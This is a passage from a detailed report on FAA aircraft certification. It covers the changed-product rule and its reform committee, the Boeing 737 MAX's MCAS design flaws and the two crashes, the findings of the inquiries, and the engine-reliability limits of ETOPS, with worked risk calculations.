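The FAA has to count earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. But section 21.19, which could end a long series of amendments by requiring a new type certificate, refers only to "the proposed change" and doesn't explicitly count the earlier ones.

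### The reform committee

Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 117 of the act concerns the certification of changed aircraft. In 2021 the FAA chartered a working group of aviation authorities from several countries, which recommended changes the following year. In April 2024 the FAA set up an industry committee. Its charter, which the FAA extended in March 2026, required it to consider the requirements of section 117 and the authorities' recommendations, and to propose objective criteria for telling substantial changes from significant ones.

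The charter called for a balance of viewpoints among members, but all 23 voting members represented aerospace companies or trade associations. Staff from the FAA and foreign authorities took part as observers.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) made 14 recommendations in its first report. The authorities' draft criteria included percentage increases in thrust or weight. The committee preferred to combine several factors, because a more powerful engine does not by itself invalidate most of the evidence about an aircraft. It noted that weight and thrust in Airbus's single-aisle family had grown by about 30 per cent, with a longer fuselage but no other change to the airframe or systems, and that regulators had not considered this substantial. The J-3 Piper Cub, a light aircraft, gained 188 per cent in thrust under one certificate.

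The committee is probably right that no single number is enough, and the authorities had said that the extent of the redesign should count for more than any threshold. But past decisions are weak evidence of which changes should count as substantial, because if regulators have been too lenient, a list of changes they did not call substantial will be too lenient as well.

### A fixed point of comparison

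The authorities wanted to measure the total change from a fixed starting point, which they call the reference type design. This is a version of the aircraft for which the maker has shown that the whole product meets one edition of the rules. The FAA would compare each later version with it to decide whether the aircraft needs a new certificate, however many versions came in between. The baseline product would still be used to decide whether a change is significant.

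In 2024 the committee was generally against a reference design separate from the baseline. In its 2026 addendum it accepts one as a compromise if the FAA goes ahead with the idea, and would let a manufacturer have several on the same certificate. Each new reference design restarts the count of changes, much as each 510(k) clearance does for a device, but it requires much more of the manufacturer, which must show that the entire aircraft, including the parts it has not changed, meets a single edition of the rules. In the study case with the old cargo rules, the manufacturer has to make two more modifications before its aircraft qualifies.

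The committee did win a concession on dates. The reference design can use the rules in force when the maker first applied, so the whole of the delayed airliner above would need to meet the January 2023 rules, while its new parts would need to meet later ones. The committee argued that a moving deadline could make some planned safety improvements commercially unworkable. A two-year difference seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of checking the whole aircraft.

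Two other requests in the 2024 report could matter more. One is for relief from the new test for products that the FAA has already approved or that are in development. The other is to let some designs continue past the threshold if the maker can justify it. The designs that have changed the most are probably already in production, so a broad exemption would cover the aircraft that prompted the reform.

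### New definitions

In July 2025 the FAA asked the committee to define its terms more clearly, and many of the addendum's 27 recommendations do this. Several of the definitions would affect how often manufacturers have to meet current rules.

Under the current guidance, a change is substantial when "most" of the existing evidence no longer applies. The committee would call a change substantial only if "nearly all" of the compliance data had to be re-established, with little or none of it reusable. Read literally, this is a harder test to meet. The authorities had argued that a finding that needs re-evaluation should count towards the total even when the maker can reuse the old data.

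The definition of "significant" would still take into account all previous relevant changes to the baseline product. A significant change would also have to affect the aircraft's key characteristics, such as its wing, engines, operating limits or crew. A change of material would qualify if it involved an entire wing or fuselage, but not if it involved individual parts.

The assumptions used for certification would no longer be valid when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the maker can't reuse its original approach to showing compliance. Examples include replacing mechanical controls with electronic ones and reducing the minimum number of pilots. The authorities had criticised an earlier wording as ambiguous and potentially too restrictive. The committee thought the authorities had misunderstood it, but removed the word "extrapolated", which had caused much of the trouble.

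The committee had first let manufacturers consider practicality while deciding which areas a change affected. The authorities objected, and the committee now agrees that a manufacturer must settle which areas are affected before it asks for an exception. An area counts as affected unless the manufacturer can show that conditions there are unchanged. Old test data may still prove that an affected area complies, but can't be used to classify it as unaffected. This rule is sound because it stops a manufacturer from using the cost of a test to argue that the test isn't relevant.

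### Disagreement over newer rules

The authorities and the committee still disagree about whether a new safety rule can make a change significant. The authorities think it can. They argue that if regulators have tightened the rules on fuel tanks since certifying an aircraft, and the maker now changes the wing, the original assumptions about fuel tank safety may no longer be valid. The committee wants significance to depend only on the design. It says it knows of no case in which a later rule changed the decision, and it fears that counting later rules would lead authorities in different countries to inconsistent answers.

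Section 21.101 is inconsistent with the FAA's guidance. The section requires the FAA to consider revisions to the rules, but under the guidance, the importance of a later rule can't make a change significant. To resolve this, the committee would let the FAA require a newer rule whenever an older one is "inadequate".

The practical difference is who must justify which rules apply. If a change is found to be significant, the latest rules apply to everything it affects, and the maker must justify each exception. Under the committee's approach, the old rules still apply to a change that is not significant, unless the FAA finds a particular rule inadequate. That would avoid applying newer versions of a dozen rules when only one is inadequate, but it relies on the FAA noticing the problem.

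In 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose a rule requiring public comment before it approves an "impractical" exception. The committee would have the FAA post these requests on its website, but let the agency skip this step if it thought comments were unlikely to add anything. Exceptions for rules that "would not contribute materially" to safety would need no public comment. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to argue that a rule adds little to safety rather than that it costs too much.

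No voting member opposed the addendum. Sixteen accepted it as written, six, including Boeing and Airbus Helicopters, accepted it with comments or exceptions, and Piper did not return a ballot. The addendum is only advice to the FAA, and it still discusses what should happen "if the FAA proceeds" with the reference type design. Section 21.101 had not been amended as of August 17, 2026. It is unclear whether the FAA has formally proposed a new rule since the addendum.

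Even a formal proposal might take years to affect an aircraft. The FAA proposed the present rule in May 1997 and issued it in June 2000. It considered further comments but left the rule unchanged, and the rule became mandatory for airliners in December 2001. At that pace, a proposal published at the end of 2026 would not bind airliner manufacturers until mid-2031.

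## What accident investigators found about the Boeing 737 MAX

Congress reopened the changed-product rule because of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Accident investigators, an international panel of regulators and a committee of the US House of Representatives examined the aircraft or the FAA's approval of it. They agree on most of the engineering but differ on how much to blame the pilots, the airlines, Boeing and the FAA.

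### Four generations on one certificate

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. Boeing brought out a second generation in the 1980s and a third, the 737 Next Generation (NG), in the 1990s, each time by amending the original certificate. The MAX is the fourth generation. Its first model was the twelfth derivative of the 1967 design, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

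Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012, when Airbus was already selling the A320neo, a rival with new engines. Boeing wanted engines with larger fans, which would burn less fuel, but the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. On the MAX, the casings of the new engines produced lift ahead of the wing as the angle increased, which tended to push the nose up further.

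FAA rules require the control column to become heavier as the pilot pulls the nose up, so that pilots do not enter a stall without noticing. The MAX risked failing to meet this requirement in some manoeuvres. Boeing kept the aircraft's shape and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used the tail to push the nose down.

The FAA issued the MAX's amended certificate on March 8, 2017. Two years later it convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a certification basis that mixed rules dating from 1967 to 2012. The certificate listed exceptions to about 40 rules. FAA staff had never doubted that the MAX qualified for an amended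 certificate, and the team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule correctly.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

MCAS operated as follows:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, the flight control computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second.
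3. The movement stopped at a set limit, or when the pilot pressed the trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again.

MCAS would normally stop once the nose came down and the vane's reading fell, but if a faulty vane kept reading high, MCAS would repeat its command for as long as the conditions that triggered it lasted. Pulling back on the column stops other automatic movements of the stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS. The pilots could stop MCAS for good only by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches between their seats.

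In Boeing's first version, MCAS worked only in steep turns at high speed, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. It needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate. In early 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, and dropped the g-force condition because an aircraft can approach a stall without a high g-force. As a result, a single faulty angle-of-attack vane could trigger a movement about four times as large in ordinary flight.

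Boeing had done its safety analysis of MCAS on Revision C of the software requirements, which had the system operate only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speed, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the more dangerous case, so the extension to low speed did not require a new analysis.

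### The hazard rating

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect. A "hazardous" failure must occur less than about once in 10 million flight hours. A "catastrophic" one must occur less than once in a billion, and under FAA guidance no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres and as "major", a milder category, in normal flight. Both ratings allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

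For the hazardous case, Boeing assumed only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard way to show compliance, because the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

The rating depended on how quickly the pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds, when the stabiliser would have moved a little over one degree. After about nine seconds it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had considered that delay plausible for an airline pilot, it would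 have needed a design that could tolerate the loss of a sensor. Boeing did not report the test to the FAA, and was not required to.

### Assumptions that had expired

Most of Boeing's assumptions had been reasonable for an earlier aircraft or an earlier version of the software.

| Boeing's assumption | Why it had seemed reasonable | What was different on the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots correct a runaway stabiliser within four seconds | FAA guidance gives test pilots one second to notice a fault and three to react | An airline pilot doesn't know that a fault is coming, or which one |
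| Crews can handle a false angle-of-attack reading | On the NG, a false reading mainly produced misleading warnings | It could also push the nose down |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | The crew would fully correct the first before the second began | A crew might correct only part of the movement each time |
| MCAS is not a novel system | Boeing's military tanker already had a version | The tanker's version compared two sensors, and pilots could override it with the column |
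| MAX pilots will have flown the NG | Airlines would replace their NGs with MAXs | Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots started on it |

The assumed three-second reaction time dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting it. FAA experiments with private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

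The FAA's review did not reexamine these assumptions, partly because the changed-product rule covers only a change and the areas it affects. MCAS was a change, but the angle-of-attack vanes it depended on were the same as on the NG and worked the same way, so they fell outside the review. The team recommended that applicants also examine the "areas affecting a change". On the MAX, this would have required someone to ask what happened to MCAS when a vane failed.

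Boeing's analysis of multiple failures considered the worst case for the angle-of-attack vanes, in which one fails and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to redo the analysis when it added MCAS. But it never examined the milder case of one false reading, which was far more likely and which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

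Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of NG documents, which left the description of MCAS scattered across several files. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on designing cockpit equipment to limit pilot error, so nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with it. The team thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate review if they had known the details of MCAS, because no existing rule covered using the stabiliser to change how heavy the control column felt.

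### Avoiding simulator training

Airlines that already flew the NG wanted to move their pilots to the MAX cheaply. The FAA assigns a level to the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft, and Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer without a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, one of the largest 737 customers, a contractual discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

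The House committee published an internal email from June 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, an existing function on the NG. Presenting MCAS as new could have led to more certification work and training. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan.

The FAA asked whether the differences between the NG and the MAX, taken together, might exceed Level B. Boeing answered that its earlier amended certificates set no precedent for counting them together and that the guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016. Around the same time, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, and no formal process required the engineers, safety specialists and training experts to agree. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the system.

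The two inquiries interpret this differently. The Joint Authorities Technical Review treats it mainly as a failure of communication and says that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". The House committee calls it a "culture of concealment". The email supports the committee's view, and so does Boeing's January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, in which the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. But scattered documents and poor guidance would have made MCAS hard to assess even if everyone at Boeing had been candid.

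### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some manufacturers to approve parts of their own designs on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, which gives them access to experts they could not afford to employ. Under the FAA's programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer still pays the employees who do this work.

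At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated about 40 per cent of the certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It kept the MCAS safety documents at first, then delegated those too. The Boeing unit that did the delegated work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of Boeing aircraft.

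The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that the extent of delegation does not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised engineers, who had to try to resolve concerns within the company before taking them to the FAA.

The House committee considers the delegation arrangement itself a conflict of interest. In 2016 one of Boeing's authorised representatives, who acted with the FAA's authority, raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty angle-of-attack data. He had identified the fault that later caused both accidents, but his colleagues dismissed his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them to the FAA. This is perhaps the strongest evidence about delegation in either inquiry.

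More FAA staff might not have been enough, because the committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA safety employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work, and 34 per cent cited fear of retribution as a reason people did not report safety problems.

### Two accidents

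On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX that was less than three months old. The replacement was a used part that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or that the crew had cut its power.

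A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times while they tried to understand conflicting speed and altitude warnings. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it expected the instructions to reduce the risk in the meantime. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that pilots do not always follow such instructions. After a 737 flown by the Cypriot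 airline Helios lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the FAA told crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched an American crew hear the horn and leave their masks off.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots cut power to the stabiliser, following the new instructions. By then the aircraft was far out of trim and flying very fast. They had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to move as speed increases, and they couldn't bring the nose up. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

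### Where the inquiries disagree

Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019 and listed nine contributing factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) summarises these as a chain of faulty design, poor crew performance and maintenance oversights. The investigators criticised MCAS, the crew's training and the failure to pass on what had happened on the flight from Bali. The investigators rejected the mechanic's photographs of his sensor check because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA closed the Florida repair shop the day the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

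Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and named MCAS alone as the probable cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, took part because an American company built the aircraft. The Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which is unusual. Flightradar24 reported that the French investigators also published separate comments.

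The NTSB accepted that MCAS had helped cause the crash but disputed three other points:

- **The sensor.** The Ethiopian investigators attributed its failure to a production defect in the aircraft's electrical system. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had torn off the vane.
- **The information given to pilots.** The Ethiopian report said that flight crews lacked documentation on MCAS. The NTSB replied that Boeing had sent it to every MAX operator four months before the crash.
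- **The crew.** The NTSB believed that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft if they had managed the situation properly under the existing procedures.

Whether a bird strike or an electrical fault caused the bad sensor reading matters less for judging MCAS than for judging Boeing's factory. Birds hit aircraft regularly, and electrical parts sometimes fail, so MCAS needed to tolerate a bad reading from either cause. Both sides have a point about information, because airlines had received written instructions but regulators had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

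The crews' role is harder to judge. The Lion Air crew on the flight from Bali recovered with the help of a third pilot. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but the first officer had only 207. The crew left the engines at high power, and the extra speed made the wheel harder to turn. The Ethiopian investigators, whose government owned the airline, should have discussed this. But even if a better crew would have survived, the FAA had approved the aircraft on the assumption that ordinary crews would respond correctly within seconds, and two crews in five months did not. The report on the first accident is more useful than the report on the second because it includes the pilots' mistakes without excusing the design.

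### What two crashes can establish

The House committee argues that because a compliant aircraft crashed twice, the regulatory system must be "fundamentally flawed". The crashes are strong evidence against the approval of this aircraft. In the years before 2019, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX had made very roughly half a million flights before the grounding. An aircraft with an average record would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of two fatal crashes in that many flights, and these two also had the same cause.

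The evidence is weaker about the certification system as a whole, which also approved most of the airliners behind that good worldwide record. Nobody has studied the many uneventful approvals of changed aircraft in the same depth, so nobody knows how often they relied on outdated assumptions or a sensor that no one had re-examined. Such weaknesses may be common but usually harmless, or they may be rare and the MAX an exception that better supervision might have caught. The crashes also showed investigators where to look, whereas the FAA's engineers in 2016 had thousands of pages of documents and no crash to guide them.

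An accident inquiry is much better at finding how a fault got through than at showing what would have stopped it. The MAX investigators could date the change in the software, find the safety analysis that Boeing had not updated, and show that the changed-product rule had left the angle-of-attack vanes outside the review. Their findings show that following the rule can miss a dangerous interaction between old and new parts, but they can't prove that a stricter review would have caught this one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about something that did not happen. A new type certificate would not have guaranteed safety either. Boeing's 787 had one, and the FAA grounded it in 2013, about 15 months after it entered service, because its batteries overheated.

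### Redesign and return to service

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor first among the safety issues, followed by its repeated commands. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It can now activate only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

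Boeing also repaired an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this. Pilots now had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA also required changes to the aircraft's wiring and to the procedures for a runaway stabiliser.

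Under the recertification, each aircraft had to receive the changes before it could carry passengers. Other countries had usually accepted the FAA's decisions, but this time they did not do so automatically. European regulators did their own review and approved the MAX in January 2021, and China did not approve it until the end of that year.

### The 2020 act and the models still awaiting approval

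Apart from its section on changed aircraft, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addresses several of the inquiries' findings. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must adopt formal systems for finding and managing safety risks.

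Starting December 27, 2022, another provision barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 has no such system, and two versions awaiting approval, the shorter 737-7 and the longer 737-10, were not ready in time. Congress then limited the rule to aircraft whose makers applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, which exempted both.

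In return, Congress required two other improvements across the MAX fleet. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which adds a calculated value as a check on the two vanes. The other is a way for pilots to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, since false ones can distract them. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), every newly built MAX must have both improvements one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and no MAX may fly without them after three years. Each delay in certifying the 737-10 therefore postpones the deadline for aircraft already carrying passengers. In December 2025 the FAA still described the 737-10 as a proposed design, and it is unclear whether the agency has approved it since.

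The FAA issued an amended certificate for the 737-7 on August 3, 2026, after almost ten years of review. The agency reports that it did or directly checked much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot behaviour (FAA, 2026). Boeing had to update the flight-control software and the crew alerts, and to redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines. The old system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The review also helped to expose and correct this fault in the MAX models already in service, whose pilots have had to limit their use of the system since 2023.

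### Boeing's certifying powers since the crashes

Every new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing used to issue these for the FAA. The FAA took over the job for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it.

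In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. After eight months, the agency found that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). In May 2025 it had already given Boeing a three-year renewal of its wider authority to act on the FAA's behalf.

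Alternating the weeks tested whether Boeing can tell that an aircraft matches its approved design. It was a sensible test because it compared the two kinds of inspector on similar aircraft over the same period. But both of the MAX aircraft that crashed left the factory with MCAS working as Boeing had designed it, so an inspector checking them against that design would have had no reason to object to MCAS.

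## Service records and longer routes for twin-engine aircraft

The FAA approved the 737 MAX before any airline had flown it, based on tests and analysis that relied partly on outdated assumptions. For flights far from an airport, the agency normally also considers how often the engines have shut down in airline service, and it may allow longer routes if shutdowns have been rare enough.

### From 60 minutes to 330

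The 60-minute limit of 1953 suited piston engines, which failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to DeSantis's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013), a history of ETOPS that draws partly on Boeing's papers. Jet engines failed much less often, and the FAA exempted three-engine jets from the limit in 1964. In 1977 it let two airlines fly twins up to 75 minutes from an airport on Caribbean routes, where the weather was mild and there were many places to land.

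Airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans because a smaller aircraft could serve routes that wouldn't fill a Boeing 747. In one of DeSantis's examples, a flight from St. Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 in a Boeing 767 with 190. The cost per passenger was about the same, but the airline needed only about half as many passengers.

Boeing began pressing the FAA to relax the limit in 1980. Lynn Helms, who ran the agency until January 1984, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. He worried less about engine reliability than about whether one engine could power the controls, electronics and de-icing. In response, Boeing gave the 767 an extra generator. It also proposed a cargo-hold fire suppression system that would last for a whole diversion, meaning a flight to an alternative airport after something goes wrong.

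McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, warned against extending the limit too early. A representative of British pilots said the change would be "tantamount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water". A twin that lost an engine over water would indeed have to divert on the other one, so the risk depended on how often this would happen and how likely the remaining engine was to keep running.

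In February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute limit, with eleven FAA representatives on board. The FAA issued its first ETOPS circular that June and has since raised the limit in steps.

| Year | Limit for twins | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes (138 in some cases) | Approval of both the aircraft and the airline |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | A lower engine shutdown rate, and normally a year of flights at 120 minutes |
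| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, when the usual diversion airports are unavailable |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes, with no fixed maximum in some regions | A still lower shutdown rate, and satellite voice communication |
| 2011 | 330 minutes for Boeing 777s with General Electric engines | Approval under the 2007 rule |

The FAA (2000) extended the limit to 207 minutes after the airlines' trade association asked for it, but did not require better engines. European regulators later argued that it should. The FAA replied that these were essentially 180-minute flights that would occasionally need a little longer. It still tells airlines to plan routes within 180 minutes of an airport if they can, because a longer diversion may be riskier.

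### One approval for the aircraft and another for the airline

The first approval covers a particular combination of airframe and engine, because the same airframe may have a good record with one company's engines and a poor one with another's. When the FAA authorised 330 minutes for 777s with General Electric engines, those with Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney engines had to wait for approval, according to Boeing (2011).

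The manufacturer must show that the aircraft can complete the longest diversion for which the manufacturer is seeking approval. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electricity and must be able to fly with heavy ice on it. Its cargo fire suppression must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the crew has to wait before landing. The manufacturer must also investigate past engine shutdowns and list the repairs and procedures that would prevent more of them. It then flies the aircraft with one engine off and other systems failed to check that the crew can cope.

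Airlines need their own approval, so the flight manual must include a statement that the finding "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS". The airline must show that it can maintain the aircraft well enough to keep the engines reliable. Its mechanics track oil consumption and inspect the aircraft before each ETOPS departure. Its planners must choose diversion airports, check the weather there and ensure the aircraft carries enough fuel to reach one after an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure.

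Under the 1988 circular, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before moving to 180. The FAA could shorten these periods if the airline proved itself in other ways. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes an accelerated method that lets an airline be approved for 180 minutes from the day it starts flying the aircraft.

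Early experience with ETOPS showed why the FAA had to examine airlines as well as aircraft. Three times in the first months, crews had to shut down engines that had run short of oil because of maintenance mistakes. In one case, according to DeSantis, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox.

### The limits on engine shutdowns

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* reproduces the thresholds for the aircraft from Appendix K to part 25 of the Code of Federal Regulations. On the ordinary route to approval, the world fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA then looks at the average engine shutdown rate over the latest twelve months, including flights that never go far from an airport.

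| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | One shutdown in every |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only if the manufacturer lists corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The FAA can also accept fewer hours or a slightly higher rate.

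Accounts differ on when the FAA adopted a numerical reliability limit. DeSantis traces the 0.05 limit to the draft circular of 1984. But the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), its proposal for the 2007 rule, says that the agency approved aircraft from 1985 to 1989 without a defined reliability standard. Instead, the agency looked for the cause of every engine problem and required a correction. The FAA's account seems more reliable, since DeSantis cites the 1988 circular for the 0.05 limit.

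### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose a twin makes an eight-hour flight, its engines fail independently, and each has a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours:

1. The two engines run for 16 engine-hours between them. The chance that one shuts down is 16 × 0.00005, or 0.0008.
2. The other engine then has to run for two more hours. The chance that it shuts down in that time is 2 × 0.00005, or 0.0001.
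3. Multiplying the two gives 0.00000008, or 8 double failures in 100 million flights.

The next table repeats this calculation for other limits.

| Shutdown rate | Length of diversion | Double failures per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 8 |
| 0.05 | 3 hours | 12 |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 0.9 |

Allowing three-hour diversions would, by itself, have raised the calculated risk by half. Because the FAA also required a lower engine shutdown rate, the calculated risk fell by about three-quarters. The shutdown rate affects the result more than the diversion time does because it enters the calculation twice, once for each engine.

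The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that every engine failure happens at the point furthest from an airport. The FAA's model instead multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. For a 5,500-nautical-mile route with an average diversion of 800 nautical miles and a rate of 0.02, this gives 5,500 × 800 × 0.02², or 1,760. The result is an index for comparing routes, not a probability. If the rate were halved to 0.01, a route twice as long with an average diversion twice as far would have the same index.

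Based on this model, the FAA decided that engines with a shutdown rate of 0.01 no longer need to limit how far a twin can fly from an airport. Beyond 180 minutes, the limit depends on whichever other system would run out first, such as fire suppression. European regulators preferred a sliding scale that gradually lowered the permitted shutdown rate from 0.014 for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones.

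### Failures with a shared cause

All these figures assume that the first engine failure makes the second no more likely. The FAA acknowledged in 2003 that the greatest danger on long flights comes from events that break this assumption. For example, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had fitted parts wrongly in the oil systems. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a 747. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel because of a unit conversion error. Extra engines would not have prevented any of these incidents.

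Even a small number of shared causes would produce more double engine failures than independent faults would. At a rate of 0.02, about one eight-hour flight in 3,100 has an engine shutdown. If one in a thousand of those shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, shared causes would add 32 double failures per 100 million flights, compared with about 2 from independent failures. Improving the engines would also do less to prevent shared-cause double failures, because halving the shutdown rate would only halve them, while it would cut independent ones by three-quarters.

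The shutdown limits are therefore only part of the protection. The FAA also discourages airlines from letting one mechanic work on both engines at once. Under the 2007 rule, newly designed ETOPS aircraft must warn the crew when they have too little fuel to reach the destination but still enough to divert. These precautions deal with causes the FAA has already seen, and nobody can measure how well they guard against new ones.

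### What 250,000 engine-hours can show

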